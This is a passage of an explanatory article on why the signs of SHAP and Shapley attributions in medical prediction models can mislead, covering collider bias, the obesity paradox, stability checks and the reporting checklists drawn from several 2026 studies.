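The scale of the output can matter as much. Consider the heavy patient with low glucose in the table of 2,000, whose marginal Shapley value for BMI was −0.006 when the output was a probability. With log-odds as the output, the average prediction is −3.18. It is −2.65 with only BMI known, −4.43 with only glucose known and −3.69 with both, so the attribution becomes

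½(−2.65 + 3.18) + ½(−3.69 + 4.43) = +0.63

When the attribution is calculated in log-odds instead of probability, the same patient, model and averaging rule give BMI a clearly positive sign. A high BMI lowers the predicted risk from 84% to 32% at high glucose and raises it from 0.6% to 2.4% at low glucose. In probability, the fall is nearly thirty times as large as the rise. In log-odds, the fall is 2.4 and the rise is 1.5, and low glucose is nearly twice as common, so the average change is positive. The heavy patient with high glucose has a negative BMI attribution on both scales.

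Sarpong and Commey argue that every feature attribution depends on assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the choices behind it. If a study leaves out the reference population or the output scale, readers do not have enough information to interpret a sign.

A sign can also be due to chance in the sample. In the diabetes regression on all ten features, the 95% confidence intervals for total, LDL and HDL cholesterol all include zero. HDL's coefficient is +5 with a standard error of about 10, so refitting the regression on resampled patients would give HDL a negative coefficient about a third of the time. HDL's negative sign in the one-feature regression is much less likely to flip.

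Flexible models have more room for such accidents. Li and colleagues trained a model of boosted decision trees that had a 0.95 chance of ranking a person with calcium deposits above one without them in the training data, but only 0.75 in new data. Logistic regression went from 0.82 to 0.77. Some of what the trees had learned was therefore noise, and attributions explain noise as readily as they explain real patterns. (The retail study found that SHAP values varied less for an inherently explainable model.)

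Caruana and colleagues guarded against this by training their pneumonia model on 100 resampled versions of the data and drawing error bars on every curve. They attributed an apparent drop in the risk of death after age 100 to mild overfitting, because there were few patients over 95 and the error bars were wide.

### Expected signs

All of these faults can also produce a sign that looks right. In the subscription example, higher advertising spending on a customer has a positive attribution, as a marketing department would expect, but the simulation gives advertising no effect. The company spends more on customers who use the product often or have upgraded recently, and these customers tend to renew anyway. The model relies on advertising spending because that one number summarizes both usage and recent upgrades.

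Usage and upgrades, unlike product need, are in the data, so adjusting for them works here. Double machine learning found no evidence that advertising has an effect (p = 0.85), but it helps only if someone thinks to run it. Nobody would add bugs to the product because the predictive model has a positive attribution for reporting bugs. But Dillon and colleagues point out that the company could easily have raised its advertising budget and learned of the mistake only when renewals failed to rise.

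In the BMI example's causal graph, glucose is only an effect of diabetes, so the positive attribution for high glucose is no more evidence of a causal effect than BMI's negative attribution is. Most readers would still take the positive sign as confirmation that the model is sensible. Analysts who investigate only surprising signs will miss the errors that agree with their beliefs.

### The order of the checks

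The first checks need only the data and the model, and the later ones need knowledge of how the data came about.

1. **Compare the sign with and without each context feature.** Fit a model with the feature alone, add the other features one at a time, and then include them all. BMI is positive alone and turns negative when blood sugar joins it, so the context is responsible, and a causal graph has to settle whether blood sugar belongs in the comparison. Asthma is negative from the start, so its explanation lies elsewhere. It isn't enough to drop one feature from the full model. In Martin and Haufe's example either blood measurement can reverse BMI's association with diabetes, so dropping only one of them may change nothing. SHAP can draw a tree beside its bar plot that groups features with overlapping information, and these are the ones to remove together.

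2. **Change the analyst's choices.** Refit the model on resampled data, then recompute the attributions with another reference population and on the other output scale. A sign that changes here is not yet worth explaining.

3. **Plot the attribution over the feature's whole range,** and separately for groups that might differ, such as patients with and without cancer.

4. **Establish the dates.** Find out whether the disease could have begun before the measurement, and what doctors did for the patient between the measurement and the outcome.

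5. **Find out who is missing.** Compare the people in the dataset with those whom the hospital, the clinic or the analyst left out.

6. **Look for causes that nobody recorded.** The discount in the subscription example would pass every earlier check with its minus sign intact. Only someone who knows how the sales staff set discounts would suspect the reason, and only an experiment or some other source of random variation could confirm it.

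The first check can also flag features whose signs look plausible. In Li and colleagues' training data, people with and without calcium deposits had almost the same pulse (medians of 79 and 80, p = 0.39), yet pulse had the fourth-largest average attribution in the final model. Most of that importance probably depends on the other features in the model, so the direction of its attribution should not be read as the effect of pulse on the arteries.

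## Whether it happens with real data and real readers

Martin and Haufe chose the equations that give BMI its negative attribution, and their analysis of real protein data did not involve BMI. To find the same reversal in real patients, researchers would need a diabetes model that uses both BMI and a blood sugar measurement, and would have to report the direction of BMI's attribution. Three studies from 2026 each lack one of these.

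### BMI in real diabetes models

*Identification of BMI-related high-risk feature combinations for diabetes among young adults* (Xu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) uses the check-up records of 103,693 Chinese adults under 40. *Predictors of Undiagnosed Diabetes in the Bangladeshi Female Population* (Sultana and Ferdushi, 2026) uses a national survey with blood tests for 7,833 women. *Explainable Machine Learning for Diabetes Prediction* (Hussain, 2026) uses eight kinds of model trained on 100,000 patient records from Kaggle, a website for sharing datasets.

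| Dataset | Target | Is blood sugar an input? | Direction of BMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young adults in China | New diabetes within three years | No | Higher BMI, higher risk |
| Women in Bangladesh | Diabetes that no doctor had diagnosed | No, it defines the target | Higher BMI, higher risk |
| Kaggle records | Diabetes | Yes, two measures | Not stated |

In the Chinese study, a boosted decision tree model gave mostly positive BMI attributions to heavy people and negative ones to lean people. The attribution crossed zero at a BMI of about 25 and rose faster above 28 to 30. In a survival regression, each extra unit of BMI was also associated with a 28% higher rate of new diabetes, after adjustment for age, sex, blood pressure, blood fats and family history.

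The collider account also predicts a positive sign here, so this result is not evidence against it. Xu and colleagues studied only people whose fasting glucose was below 5.6 millimoles per litre, and left out 7,910 people with higher readings. Their selection holds glucose roughly fixed at a low level, where BMI's association with diabetes is also positive in the table of 2,000 patients. They describe a second model with fasting glucose as an input, but report results only for the first. Even the second model would be a weak test if it used the same people, because the reversal is most likely among the people they excluded.

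In Bangladesh, women with undiagnosed diabetes had an average BMI of 24.7, compared with 22.9 for the other women. BMI also adds points in the scoring chart that Sultana and Ferdushi designed for health workers. They report SHAP values only as a ranking, with BMI below place of residence, wealth and education.

Their target can produce misleading signs of its own, because the comparison group includes women who already know that they have diabetes. Suppose 12% of heavy women and 8% of the others have diabetes, and doctors have diagnosed two thirds of the heavy diabetics but only a quarter of the others. Then 4% of heavy women and 6% of the others have undiagnosed diabetes, so a high BMI would look protective. That did not happen in this survey, but the positive sign is weak evidence, since the model could hardly tell the two groups apart. At the threshold that Sultana and Ferdushi chose,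 it flagged 90% of the women with undiagnosed diabetes and 75% of the women without it. (They report that changing the threshold raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.56 to 0.80, which is impossible, because that measure covers all thresholds at once.)

Hussain's models come closest to the published example. Their inputs include glucose and HbA1c, the standard measure of average blood sugar, and BMI is among the four most important features. But the text describes the direction of the attributions only for the two blood measurements. Tables list five patients' attributions for each model, and 26 of the 40 BMI attributions are negative. Without the patients' BMIs, we can't interpret these signs, because the negative attributions may belong to lean patients.

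The records also differ importantly from Martin and Haufe's equations. When Hussain retrained the models on HbA1c and glucose alone, six of the eight gave identical results on 20,000 test records. Each identified 1,146 of the 1,700 people with diabetes, with no false positives. Most likely, everyone above certain readings has diabetes in this dataset, as would happen if the readings helped to define the label. For those patients, BMI adds nothing once the model has their blood sugar readings. BMI may still matter for the other 18,854 people, 2.9% of whom have diabetes. Anyone with the dataset could check this by plotting BMI's attribution against BMI for that group.

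None of the three studies reports a negative sign for BMI, but they also don't test whether one appears when the model's inputs include the patient's blood sugar.

### Other features that change sign

Other features in the Chinese study do change direction. The table gives hazard ratios, which show how many times higher or lower the rate of new diabetes is for each extra unit of a feature. A ratio below 1 means the rate falls as the feature increases.

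| Feature | Alone | With the other features |
|---|---|---|
| BMI | 1.315 | 1.284 |
| Age | 1.038 | 0.989 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 1.042 | 0.998 |
| Total cholesterol | 1.426 | 0.991 |

After adjustment, the ratios for three of the eight features in the regression fall from above 1 to below it. None of the three adjusted ratios is statistically distinguishable from 1, so it is safer to say the associations disappear than that they reverse. Yet total cholesterol had the second-largest average attribution in the decision-tree model. Xu and colleagues sensibly decline to call it an independent risk factor.

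A dementia study offers a better candidate for a real suppressor. In *Glial biomarkers improve classification of cognitive impairment*, Türkegün Şengül and Nemutlu Samur (2026) trained models on spinal fluid proteins from 333 older adults, 91 of whom had very mild or mild dementia. Average levels of one protein, NrCAM, differed by only 0.04 standard deviations between people with and without dementia. But in a model that used only the proteins, NrCAM had a larger average attribution than Aβ42, an established marker of Alzheimer's disease whose average levels differed by 0.89 standard deviations.

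NrCAM has a correlation of 0.83 with osteopontin, another protein in the model, and osteopontin was higher in the impaired group. If something unrelated to dementia raises both proteins, the model can use NrCAM to correct the osteopontin level for it, just as the breakfast model uses carbohydrates to correct a glucose reading. This would explain why NrCAM ranks so high even though it shows no visible difference between the groups. But the model was trained on only 265 people, and the researchers computed the attributions on those same people, so overfitting or an interaction between proteins could also be responsible.

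BMI can also drop out of a model. In the study of calcium deposits in the heart's arteries, people with deposits had a median BMI of 26.9, compared with 24.6 for people without them. Li and colleagues included BMI among their candidate features, but the selection procedure discarded it and kept related features such as blood pressure and fatty liver disease. A reader who saw only the final chart might conclude that weight is irrelevant to the arteries.

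These cases show that context changes attributions in real data, but not how often it does. The frequency would also depend on the method. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels and others on Integrated Gradients, in which changing the reference case from zero to the average could reverse the sign of the attribution for most features of the same input.

### The obesity paradox

The closest dispute over real data is about survival among people who already have an illness such as heart disease. Heavier patients in this group often die at a lower rate than leaner ones. Researchers call this the obesity paradox because a high BMI raises the risk of getting such illnesses.

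*Association of body mass index and long-term mortality in patients*, a study of the LIPIDOGRAM cohorts, uses a causal diagram to present the paradox as collider bias. Obesity may shorten lives largely by causing cardiometabolic diseases. Those diseases also have other causes, some of which affect survival. Disease is then a collider between BMI and these other causes, so restricting a study to people with the disease, or to people without it, creates an association between BMI and the other causes.

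In an invented example, the other cause is smoking. A quarter of people smoke, whatever their weight. Over the study period, heart disease kills 20% of the non-smokers and 40% of the smokers who have it, again whatever their weight. Everyone without heart disease has a 10% risk of death.

| | High BMI | Normal BMI |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People with heart disease | 200 | 80 |
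| Smokers among them | 80 (40%) | 50 (62.5%) |
| Deaths among people with heart disease | 56 (28%) | 26 (32.5%) |
| Deaths in the whole group | 136 (13.6%) | 118 (11.8%) |

A high BMI raises mortality in the population, but heavy heart patients survive more often than lighter ones. Heart patients of normal weight are more likely to smoke than heavy ones, because excess weight can't explain their illness. A model that predicts death from BMI and heart disease would give BMI an attribution of −0.002 for a heavy heart patient and +0.012 for one of normal weight. BMI shows the same pattern among patients with high glucose.

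Some epidemiologists accept that this bias exists but reply that it is too small to account for the paradox, or accounts for only part of it. A diagram can't answer them, because its arrows have no sizes. In the example, the bias is the difference in the share of smokers multiplied by the extra risk from smoking:

(0.40 − 0.625) × (0.40 − 0.20) = −0.045

The bias is large only if both factors are large. If smoking added 5 percentage points to a heart patient's risk instead of 20, the bias would shrink to about 1 point. If smoking still added 20 points but excess weight added 5, the paradox would disappear, because 33% of heavy patients would die, compared with 32.5% of the others. Collider bias can therefore explain an observed paradox only if it is larger than any real harm that weight does to patients.

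Researchers can also adjust for the causes they have measured, which removes the part of the bias that comes from them. Among the smokers with heart disease, 40% die in both weight groups, and among the non-smokers with heart disease, 20% do. If a paradox remains after adjustment, collider bias can explain it only if there is a strong cause that nobody measured. Weight loss from the illness itself could produce the same pattern, so a remaining paradox doesn't prove that such a cause exists.

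The critics' question about size also applies to blood sugar. BMI's attribution turns negative only if high glucose is common enough among heavy people without diabetes, and a clinic can measure how common it is.

### How published studies describe the sign

In their methods, Türkegün Şengül and Nemutlu Samur write that "a negative SHAP value indicates a risk-reducing (protective) effect". They word their results more carefully, mostly as associations with the model's predicted probability. But a reader who applied the definition to those results would conclude that high Aβ42 in the spinal fluid is protective, because its attributions were negative. The usual explanation for low levels in patients is that plaques in the brain trap the protein. If so, the level in the fluid is a consequence of the disease, as glucose is in the BMI example, and raising it would not necessarily protect anyone.

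Causal wording is harder to notice when the conclusion is true. Based partly on a SHAP plot, Xu and colleagues write that above a certain range BMI "substantially amplified future diabetes risk". Genetic studies and trials support a causal effect of BMI, but the plot would look the same if BMI were only a marker for something else. Sultana and Ferdushi call their top-ranked features "drivers" of undiagnosed diabetes, although the ranking doesn't even show whether each feature raises or lowers the predicted risk.

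Sarpong and Commey call causal misreading a "pervasive failure" and list three kinds of statement that they say have appeared in applied papers:

- A feature caused the prediction to be positive.
- Raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution.
- One feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon.

The second statement is wrong even for a simple linear model. In the earlier example, where each unit of BMI adds one percentage point of risk, a patient with a BMI of 32 has an attribution of +0.07, but one more unit of BMI would raise the prediction by only 0.01. The first statement is about the model and can be defended for some methods, such as marginal Shapley values, which measure the effect of changing an input. The third is about the world, and no standard attribution supports it without further assumptions.

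Sarpong and Commey give no citations or counts for these statements, so "pervasive" is their judgement. The studies described here are not a representative sample, so they can't show how common the wording is either. Measuring that would require drawing papers at random and having several readers classify each sentence about an attribution.

Li and colleagues explicitly describe their SHAP rankings as "model-attribution results rather than causal effects", and repeat the warning in the caption of the beeswarm plot, where a hurried reader is most likely to see it. In their discussion, they still suggest what the important features might reflect in the body. For pulse, which barely differed between the groups, they mention the nervous system's control of the heart, stiff arteries and fitness. They label these explanations as hypotheses, but readers may remember a plausible mechanism and forget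 that it was a hypothesis.

A paper's text can also give a different sign from its table. For one patient in Hussain's gradient boosting model, the table gives glucose an attribution of +0.573, but the text gives it as −0.573 and says that glucose slightly reduced the prediction.

### What the guidance asks for

In a checklist published in July 2026, Sarpong and Commey ask authors to state the choices behind an attribution, such as how the method handles a missing feature and which reference it compares the case with. They also relay a recommendation that, for models built on tabular data, authors report marginal Shapley values by default and discuss conditional ones when the features are meaningfully related. For the heavy patient with high glucose, BMI's marginal score is more negative than its conditional score. Full reporting would let a reader reproduce this score, but it wouldn't show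 whether glucose is a cause or an effect of diabetes. Sarpong and Commey therefore require a separate causal model for any causal claim.

Medical researchers already have TRIPOD+AI, a standard for reporting prediction models, and PROBAST+AI, a tool for judging their risk of bias. Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026), in *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, argue that neither concentrates on how to check an explanation. They propose three safeguards:

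1. **An interpretability checkpoint.** Researchers confirm that the explanations make clinical sense, both overall and for single patients.
2. **A stability test.** Researchers repeat the SHAP analysis, for example on 1,000 resampled datasets. The model fails if influential features change rank substantially or point in inconsistent directions.
3. **A causal plausibility assessment.** Researchers compare the influential features with medical knowledge, ideally with the help of a causal graph.

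Zhang and colleagues also warn that SHAP values are not evidence of causal effects and may reflect confounding or faults in the data.

The stability test would catch signs due to chance, such as HDL cholesterol's in the small diabetes dataset. In the published example, three million training cases make the pattern very stable, so the test would miss BMI's negative sign. The asthma pattern in the pneumonia data was also stable enough for a second team to find it two decades later.

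The plausibility assessment could go wrong in either direction. BMI is an established cause of diabetes, so a reviewer who checks only the list of features would pass the model. A reviewer who also checks the signs might reject it, although its predictions are as accurate as the features allow. High glucose would pass both reviews because its positive sign is expected. The assessment works better if the reviewer first draws the causal graph and determines which sign an accurate model should have.

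### Testing what readers conclude

Careful wording helps only if it changes what readers believe, and none of the studies above tested whether it does. According to Sarpong and Commey, most evaluations of attribution methods examine mathematical or computational properties without involving people. Evaluations in which experts use explanations for real tasks are rare, though they are often the most relevant to decisions. Sarpong and Commey note that these evaluations are expensive and have low statistical power.

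The BMI example suggests how to design a study of this misreading. Researchers could show doctors a chart with a negative attribution and ask what the model would predict if someone entered a higher value and left the other inputs alone. They could then ask what would happen to the patient's risk if the patient's actual value rose. For BMI in the published model, the correct answers are usually a lower prediction and a higher risk. A doctor who answers "lower" to both has read the sign as causal.

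An unfamiliar protein with the same attributions would make a better test than BMI. Doctors know that excess weight causes diabetes, so with BMI they can answer the second question without looking at the chart. With the protein, the correct answer to that question would be that they can't tell from the chart.

To test a warning, the researchers would print it on a randomly chosen half of the charts. If 50% of readers made the causal mistake without the warning and 35% with it, the study would need about 170 readers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A study with 20 doctors per group would probably miss the difference.

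The same design could compare explanations written by language models. A language model given only the features' names, values and attributions has no information about how the data arose. It can correctly write that a patient's protein level lowered the predicted risk compared with the average. If it writes that the protein protects the patient, it adds a causal claim that the attributions do not support. Medical knowledge from its training might prevent this mistake for BMI, but would help less with an unfamiliar protein. Researchers could randomise the verb ("lowered" or "protects") as well as the warning, to see which influences readers more.
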